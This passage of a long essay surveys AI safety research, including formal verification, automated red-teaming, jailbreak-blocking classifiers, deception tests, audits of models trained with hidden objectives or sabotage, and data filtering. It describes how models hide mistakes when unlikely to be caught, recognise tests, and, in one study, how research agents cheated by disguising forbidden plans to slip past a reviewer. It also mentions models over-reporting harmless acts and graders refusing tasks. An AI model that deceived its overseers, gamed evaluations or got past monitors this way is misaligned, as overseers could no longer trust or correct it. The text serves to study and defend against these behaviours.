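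*SAFE and Secure* describes a later method that puts the adversary back into the analysis by combining an explicit adversary model with a classification of faults. The method groups errors by their immediate effects instead of their causes, so an analyst would treat a late message as the same error whether a thief delayed it or a cable failed. It also requires analysts to write down the assumptions that other analyses leave implicit.

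### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying proofs to powerful AI systems, including systems whose internal workings nobody understands. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

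In one of their examples, an AI translates software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model describes what an attacker can and can't do. As with Lowe's intruder, people supply this description, and the proof covers anything the attacker does within those limits.

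World models often have to include people, who are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without estimating how likely each one is, and requiring the verifier to check them all. The payment proof already did this by letting Ana and Ben take any permitted step at any time.

The verifier can offer guarantees of different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They place one form of automated red-teaming at level 4 and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. Even a perfect proof is only as reliable as its world model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, they say, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality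 with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

The specification can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally, and that a simpler substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for that substitute. The payment rule, for example, uses two approvals as a substitute for legitimacy. An AI trying to get more payments through could satisfy the rule by sending Ben so many requests that he approves them without reading them.

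The main criticism is that these difficulties matter more than the proof. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why. If he is right, the approach still depends on the knowledge of harm that it seemed to make unnecessary.

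Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. He notes that engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also argues that a verifier would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone.

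Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model used in a proof can be inexact as long as it errs on the side of caution. To prove that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies. But Dickson also mentions that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell with gene-editing tools. Ammann's check would not cover this, because the DNA could enter the cell without the virus's proteins. Even if a cautious model doesn't have to simulate a body, the people or AI building it still need to know the routes by which harm could occur.

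Ammann agrees with the critics that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what one individual does. She thinks it works better for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple's direction to pursue these ideas, but has since changed its plans. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled plans to fund specialised AI systems for this work because general models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for those systems to mathematical tools and widened the range of systems the tools should cover. Ammann also wrote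 that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards had become less likely.

The programme now starts with cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027. Proofs suit software better than most of the physical world, and there is some evidence that they work for software. In an earlier DARPA project, components with formal proofs, including the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. But writing the proofs took a lot of skilled work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA hopes that AI will reduce this work. Even if proofs succeed for software, Dickson's objection about bodies and societies would remain.

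### Who has to know about the harm

A program can check a proof without any information about its subject. If an engineer replaced "approve", "pay" and every other word in the payment proof with nonsense, the checker would still accept it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be only a few hundred lines of code. They also suggest training an AI to find proofs using only mathematics and computer science, so that it would learn little about the outside world. A system with no knowledge of fraud or disease could therefore do much of the verification.

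Even so, if a proof failed, such a system might generate a harmful plan. A model checker would still find Ana's four steps if nonsense words replaced the real ones, and anyone who knew what the words stood for could follow them. The developer could make the system report only that the proof had failed, but then engineers wouldn't know what to repair, whereas Lowe could correct the protocol because he could see the attack. Ammann wants AI systems to produce more counterexamples, to show people where their specifications have gaps.

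Someone also has to write the description that the checker uses, which must specify what counts as harm, what people can do, and how the system will respond. For each method, the table gives the first two and an example of something that would defeat the method.

| Method | Harm to prevent | What people can do | An omission that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person payment rule | Money goes out with one person's approval | Approve payments and change names | One person controls two accounts |
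| Lowe's protocol check | The bank mistakes someone else for Ana | Intercept, send and replay messages, and use the network normally | The thief can break the encryption |
| Encryption proof | The adversary learns which message Ana sent | Read the encrypted message and compute for a feasible time | The adversary can watch how the receiver handles fragments |
| Young and Leveson's method | Losses that the analysts choose | Actions in the scenarios that the analysts consider | A cause that nobody considers |
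| Guaranteed safe AI | Effects that the specification forbids | Actions that the world model allows | Someone tampers with the hardware |

Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have exploited the last omission, breaking into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

A description of harm doesn't have to contain a plan. "Money went out with one person's approval" describes a state, not how anyone would bring it about. Listing what people can do needs more thought, but within the software, an engineer can copy every permitted step from the code, including the change of name, without considering whether it would help a thief. An AI that could not represent harmful plans could probably do the same.

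Outside the software, there is no code to copy from. Ana might know Ben's password, bribe him, or forge an invoice that he approves in good faith. An engineer would be unlikely to think to include these possibilities without some idea of how they could lead to a theft. An AI without that idea would leave them out, and its proof would still succeed.

These methods therefore give the best reason to doubt that a defender must represent each harmful plan, since a few abilities can stand for countless plans. They give much less reason to think a defender can know nothing about harm, because the abilities that matter are often those that somebody recognised as dangerous. Leaving out an ability is also worse than leaving a plan off a bank's list of known frauds, because the analysis then misses every plan that uses that ability, and people may trust the result more because it comes with a proof.

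Both Ammann and Dalrymple's group propose a precaution against omissions. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Like anomaly detection, this needs no description of the harm. If the model included Ben's travel, the monitor might stop a payment his account approved while he was on a flight, but it would not stop one he approved at his desk because of a forged invoice, since nothing it could observe would contradict the model.

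## Red-teaming and alignment research

Ammann and her critics agree that proofs are poorly suited to chatbots. Nobody can specify in advance everything a chatbot should and shouldn't say, so developers look for its failures mainly by trying to cause them, which they call red-teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations in the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats. Testers adopt an adversary's point of view to find weaknesses before real adversaries do.

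### A loop of questions, answers and scores

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A tester model writes questions, the model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer for harm. The scores guide the tester's next questions. The researchers used this loop to look for offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model.

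In the first round, the tester needed no description of harm. Perez and colleagues had it continue a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote half a million. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive, but the chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the full set, or 3.7%. As in software fuzzing, a large number of ordinary inputs and a way to recognise failure were enough to find many failures.

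In later rounds, the tester has to learn which questions cause harm. One method shows it five earlier questions as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the chance that the answer was offensive. A question whose answer scored 0.9 is therefore about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one whose answer scored 0.5. Reinforcement learning instead trains the tester to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original way of writing. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the tester kept exploiting a single weakness. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

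The judge has to represent the harm, though sometimes very simply. To detect offensive language, Perez and colleagues trained a smaller language model on labelled conversations. To detect leaked training data, they only needed a program that searched for replies containing 13 consecutive words from the training text, and it found 1,709. A judge built for one harm is of little use against others, and they note that a hate speech classifier won't detect misinformation.

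The tester will also exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a judge gave a polite answer about whether a cat can be a friend a 98.7% probability of being toxic. No human participant in the study wrote a question whose answer scored above 50%, which the paper treats as evidence that automated testing finds more failures. Some of the automated tester's advantage may instead come from such errors by the judge.

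People and programs also tend to find different failures. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in an earlier collection of human tests. Some of the failures also suggested a fix. For example, the chatbot repeated an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in its training text, so a developer could remove the joke before training the next model.

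More recently, researchers have also looked for general descriptions of failures, not just individual examples. Abstractive red-teaming, a method Anthropic announced in March 2026, searches for categories of questions that reliably make a model violate its intended character. A category includes questions nobody has tried, much as a fraud rule with the reporting limit as a variable covers amounts no thief has deposited.

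### Training classifiers on invented requests

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets round a model's refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifier models to block jailbreaks by screening users' requests and the main model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues first write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests of every kind on the list and answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks. The researchers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.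 The second estimates the danger after each word or part of a word, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The examples come from a helpful-only model, which has been trained to answer every request and has had no training to refuse harmful ones. An ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful examples. Even with a helpful-only model, Sharma and colleagues had to remove accidental refusals from the data, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

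Models that grade attacks can also refuse the task. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public contest in which an ordinary Claude model graded the attackers' results. The model refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that repairing the grader, partly by using a helpful-only model, would have changed 0.26% of all grades. That share is small, but successful attacks are rare, and the main purpose of the test is to find them.

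Writing good harmless examples matters too. The first prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless to most customers. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, among other changes. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. In automated tests with disguises that were not in the training data, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without them.

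The successor system refuses fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use and added about 1% to the compute needed for an answer, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version. But the base-rate problem from fraud detection remains. If ten requests in a million sought help with a weapon, the system would wrongly refuse about 500 harmless ones. Even if it caught all ten harmful requests, about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. These mistakes are more tolerable than a bank's false alarms, which take up investigators' time, because a refused user can rephrase the question.

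People have attacked these systems for thousands of hours. In the prototype's test, 183 active participants tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer to count. By a stricter standard, the most successful participant got answers to six.

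Because making a weapon takes many steps, Sharma and colleagues concentrated on jailbreaks that work for nearly every question. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer about each, the chance of getting good answers about all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill a gap from another source.

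Attackers in the public contest spent about 3,700 hours, and one found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the successor without finding such a jailbreak, though they found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government AI institutes for attacking versions of it. The hours don't measure how much stronger the successor is, because the testers and conditions were different.

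Sharma and colleagues also tried screening with a larger model that had only instructions or, in one version, 32 examples. Their classifiers, built from a smaller model, blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. Adding more invented examples and more kinds of disguise generally improved the classifiers further. Describing the forbidden content was therefore less effective than also generating many instances of it. For the system as a whole, this supports the strong version of the claim that a defender needs someone to generate harmful plans, although the classifier itself only has to recognise them.

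### Writing a test for deception

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It often involves testing for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and deception is the clearest example.

Suppose an AI that handles a company's payments loses money through a mistake and then has to write the weekly report. Hiding the mistake is worth $g$ to it if nobody finds out, and being caught costs it $c$. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, a system that weighed these would hide the mistake when

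$$(1-p)\,g > p\,c.$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 9$, the system would lie only if it thought the chance of being caught was below 10%. A test in which an accountant obviously checks every payment would miss this system. Test designers have to work out when a deceptive system would expect to get away with a lie, and build a test that looks like that situation.

The test author also has to distinguish a lie from an error. A study of automated researchers, discussed below, defines deception as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. A test based on this definition needs evidence of what the model believes when it is not under pressure. The test author therefore has to represent the deceptive plan, including what the model would hide and why, but can leave the model to generate the lie.

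If a model can tell that a test situation is artificial, the test may not show how it would behave in real use. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) notes concerns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some evaluations as tests, and says that scores from extreme or implausible scenarios probably understate its misbehaviour slightly. The test's designer therefore has to think of a believable situation in which deception would benefit the model.

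Petri is a tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario and what to look for. One AI, the auditor, plays the user, invents documents and software tools for the scenario, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. An AI judge scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user. In the first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge because a judge might favour models from its own developer. There was slight evidence of this bias in some judges.

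As of October 2025, Anthropic found that models were good at varying a scenario that a person had outlined but not especially good at inventing test strategies from scratch. People still came up with the basic plan for most tests, and the AI filled in the details. Early automated auditors asked leading questions, created obviously artificial situations or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic publishes reports called system cards about new models and their risks, and it had already used automated auditors for those of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

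### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers can't measure what share of an ordinary model's flaws an audit finds, because they don't know how many flaws the model has. They therefore train models to have a particular flaw and check whether auditors discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind version of this test, in which one team trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and other teams investigated the model without knowing the goal.

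A human auditor can attempt such a puzzle only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, as a doctor might settle on an illness and never check for abuse. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents might succeed less often on other models, since Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agents.

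A second Anthropic agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described to it, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent looked for problems that nobody had described. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read. The agents were more reliable when someone had already described the harm, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

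Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models for a larger test, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 flaws, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and planted each in two ways. One was to train the new model on 3,000 conversations in which a helpful-only Claude model acted out the flaw. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it had shown the flaw. They also checked for unintended behaviour, which training on narrow harmful examples can cause.

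The flawed models often confessed when asked, which a model that was hiding something might not do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had one AI generate questions that drew out confessions and another rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They trained the models on the rewritten answers, using a weaker and a stronger method. To test auditors realistically, they had to work out how auditors would question a model and teach the model to resist.

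The auditing agent could make ten guesses at each model's flaw. When it only held ordinary conversations, one of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue. Tools that examined or altered the network's internal activity did worse, and one intended to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

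Giving the agent results from Petri's standard instructions lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that those instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The Petri results helped the agent identify models that deferred too much to users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts, but its successes on a flaw related to animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A fixed set of test scenarios directs attention towards the harms its designers thought of.

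How the researchers planted a flaw strongly affected how easy it was to find. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the flaw from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations, the improvement was modest and mostly disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Real flaws may resemble neither kind, so these percentages can't show how many real flaws an audit would catch.

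Audits have caught more blatant problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor, a person working with an AI agent, identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

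Anthropic's audits of real models were less successful. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, the company acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the permitted limits. Such an exercise is easy to write once someone has thought that a model might exceed those limits to succeed.

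### AI systems that repair other AI systems

Once researchers have a test for a failure, an AI can use it to search for a fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks.

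For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to train a small model, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model starts with a score of $s_0$ on a test and reaches $s$ after training, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed a fraction

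$$f = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

of the gap. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. An agent therefore gains little from a repair that works on only one version of a failure.

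The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents knew nothing about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

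Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Some repaired models also lost some of their abilities. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but its test of following instructions was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten repaired models, and five of them dropped by 9.5 to 12 points.

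The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitor and a later review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues had expected cheating and hidden the test questions in advance. To do that, they too had to consider what an adversary might do, in this case their own research agents.

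In a final experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After training on this data, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released.

For all of this to work, someone must already have described the failure and written a test for it. The agents relied heavily on earlier research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one published approach. Chen and colleagues say that unknown failures are a problem for the method, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. Their study is good evidence that an AI can repair a harm from a description, but much weaker evidence that it can discover harms nobody has thought of.

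### Dividing the work between systems

In most of these projects, the model that generates harmful material is separate from the one the public uses. This is the strongest practical case against the premise that a defender must itself hold a description of a harmful plan, because the developer can restrict access to the first model and release a second that never writes an attack. The two models can also belong to different companies. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models.

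| Job | Who can do it | What it has to model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing attacks and harmful examples | A restricted helpful-only model | Generates harmful requests, and sometimes answers to them |
| Grading answers | A restricted judge | Represents the harm well enough to recognise a useful answer |
| Screening requests and answers | A separate classifier | Represents the forbidden kinds of content |
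| Working for users | The released model | Represents where a request, or its own action, could lead |

The last row is the hardest to remove. A separate classifier can screen conversations, but Anthropic's successor system also uses a probe, a small program that classifies content as harmful or not from patterns in the released model's internal activity as it processes a request. Anthropic found that the probe and the separate classifier caught different attacks. If the released model didn't represent the harm internally, the probe would probably have much less to detect.

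Recognising harm also requires connecting things that look innocent separately. Some attackers had the model disguise its answers in harmless words, so that a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it. When Anthropic built a classifier that checked the question and answer together, successful attacks fell by more than half. A released model working on a long task also has to connect the user's earlier messages, the files it reads and the action it is about to take. An outside classifier could check some of this, but it would need the same information and would have to understand the task nearly as well.

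A crude representation of harmful plans can mislead the released model. In tests with Petri, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, where the models found evidence of wrongdoing. Some tried to report the company even when the supposed crime was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They had apparently reacted to the story's resemblance to wrongdoing without working out what the dumping would do. To avoid such mistakes, a model has to represent a plan's consequences as well as its appearance, but it doesn't have to be willing to write harmful plans.

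Dividing the work therefore makes it easier for a developer to withhold the ability to generate attacks than the ability to recognise harm. The developer may still have to train a model that knows about attacks. Perez and colleagues used the same underlying model as tester and chatbot, and expected this to help because the two would know many of the same things. For instance, the tester could ask about a person whose email address the chatbot had memorised.

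A helpful-only model used for red-teaming lacks the released model's training to avoid harm, but the two can share the same pretraining. If a developer removes harmful material from the shared pretraining data, neither model learns from it. The developer then has to teach that material to the red-teaming model separately or train another model on the unfiltered text.

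## What models lose when harmful material is left out of training

One way to test whether defence requires knowledge of harm is to leave that knowledge out of training and measure what gets worse, as researchers did with the protein models trained without viruses. Several teams have made similar comparisons with language models, but they mostly measured what the models knew or wrote, and seldom tested whether the models could defend against harm.

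### Filtering out toxic language

In an early comparison, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of filtering out toxic language, such as insults, threats and attacks on groups of people. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on large collections of text, mostly from the web. A classifier scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, and they trained each model only on documents below a chosen score. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text in response to prompts meant to elicit it and, after further training on labelled examples, how well it identified toxic text.

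The strictest filter removed 39% of one training collection. The filtered model's score for writing toxic text fell by 52%, and its score for identifying toxic text fell by an average of 5%, though the drop varied widely between tests. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups that a language model had written, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. It fell most, from 84.2 to 75.6, on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech meant to defeat detectors.

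Two other results suggest that the kind of text the model learned from mattered more than the amount. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 8% of documents least likely to be toxic, the model became 1.4% better than the unfiltered one at identifying toxic text, though its score for writing such text also rose by 15.6%. Removing more than half the collection for low quality improved identification by 1.8%. Further training on labelled examples did not make up for what the toxicity filter had removed.

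### Adding toxic language back

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the total, in steps of 5%, and the researchers trained two models for each proportion. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose. A moderate share also raised their scores on a test of general knowledge.

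Li and colleagues explain the improvement by how a neural network stores concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, so that moving along the direction means more or less of the concept. It usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. If a network represents $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $M$, at least one concept must have an entanglement of at least

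$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

With three concepts in two dimensions, for example, this is 0.5.

Suppose a network was trained on so little abuse that its direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with its direction for slang. Shifting the network's activity 10 units away from toxicity also shifts it 8 units away from slang, and a detector that relies on the toxicity direction will tend to mistake slang for abuse. More examples of abuse should help the network separate the two. Li and colleagues tested this idea on tiny networks that had to represent 12 sequences in 4 dimensions. The directions for sequences that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, but the overlap dropped sharply as the researchers added examples.

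The evidence from the larger models is less direct. The researchers trained a probe on the activity of each model's 384 attention heads, the parts that relate words in a text to one another, with one probe per head. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate at telling toxic statements from harmless ones when 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data than when there were none. The difference is small, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes also rose, and developers can use these heads to steer the model.

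Steering means shifting the activity of chosen heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on ToxiGen prompts after different treatments, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
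| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the last row exaggerates its advantage. A fairer comparison is between this model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, because those settings worsened prediction by about the same amount. On the ToxiGen prompts, the model trained on 4chan posts is still less toxic, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. On a second set of prompts, its advantage disappears, with a score of 14.3 against 13.3.

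When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues also used an automated attack to try to force harmful answers from strongly steered models. It succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts with the model trained on 10% 4chan posts and 46% with the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

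The two studies suggest that a model needs examples of toxicity to recognise it well, and that developers can more easily suppress toxicity in a model that represents it clearly. This fits the weak version of the claim, that a defender has to represent the harm. But the results are only indirect evidence about harmful plans, because toxicity is a property of a piece of text, and an insult, unlike a plan, has no later steps to foresee.

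### Removing knowledge of biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed precise technical knowledge instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to leave out the knowledge needed to answer WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Researchers can therefore use the questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

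The researchers had a language model compile a list of technical terms. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that used the terms harmlessly. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

A program that always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues made versions that are harder to guess. On the version that hides the other answers from the model, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in the models' common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted further training meant to restore the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as models whose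 safeguards were added after pretraining.

The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by having a language model rewrite biology texts to be wrong. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use knowledge given to them. A language model wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which the models answered with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had kept them from storing certain facts, but they could still use those facts when given them.

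Bank software could be in the same position. If the bank supplied the examiners' manual, a model trained without any text about structuring could look up the rules and might then recognise the three deposits of $9,000 as structuring. This supports the objection to premise 4 that someone other than the defender can hold the description. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let its model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when working for trusted users.

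However, their test doesn't show how well such a model would reason about harm. The questions were supposed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could answer many of them by finding the right sentence. It is harder to work out where an unfamiliar series of steps leads, or to notice a scheme that the manual leaves out. The main experiments measured knowledge, general ability and resistance to tampering. They did not measure this kind of reasoning, or compare filtered and unfiltered models on any defensive task, such as screening a suspicious order or reviewing a laboratory's safety plan.

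Circuit breaking, another safeguard in the study, blocks the use of supplied knowledge as well. It is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text while preserving its activity on other text. Models with this safeguard did badly on the questions even when the abstract contained the answer. That hinders an attacker who looks up the missing facts, but it would also hinder a defender, because a screening model couldn't use a description of the danger it was meant to detect.

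### Propensities and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that their results seem to conflict with earlier findings on toxicity. Li and colleagues had found toxic text useful, and another team had found that its models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien's team tested these models and confirmed that filtering had not made them consistently harder to tamper with.

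The researchers conjecture that the studies removed two different things. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are propensities, which a model can show without precise knowledge. A model may have to understand such behaviour to avoid it. Scientific and engineering facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents. A developer can therefore remove those documents to keep the model from learning the facts, without making it behave worse.

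Even if the conjecture is right, it covers only how the model behaves. A well-behaved model can still be useless to a defender who needs the missing facts. For example, the protein models trained without viral data had no toxic propensities to control, but they became worse at predictions that vaccine designers could use.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested language models on a task closer to defence. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed whole documents about medicine from the training data for some models, and only the medical words and phrases for others.

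Removing words was more thorough than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with words removed predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The filtered models could still give false answers instead of "I don't know", such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

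Rathi and Radford then checked whether the filtered models could still recognise medicine. Probes could tell medical words from other words nearly as well in these models as in an unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The researchers also trained the models to decline health questions and answer others. The model trained without medical words declined new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents did badly because it declined other questions almost as often as health questions.

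The researchers propose that the first model learned to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. This is enough to recognize a medical question, but it doesn't help to tell one medical subject from another. The filtered models did struggle to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A hospital might use such a model to pass medical questions on to a doctor, but it could not rely on the model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations.

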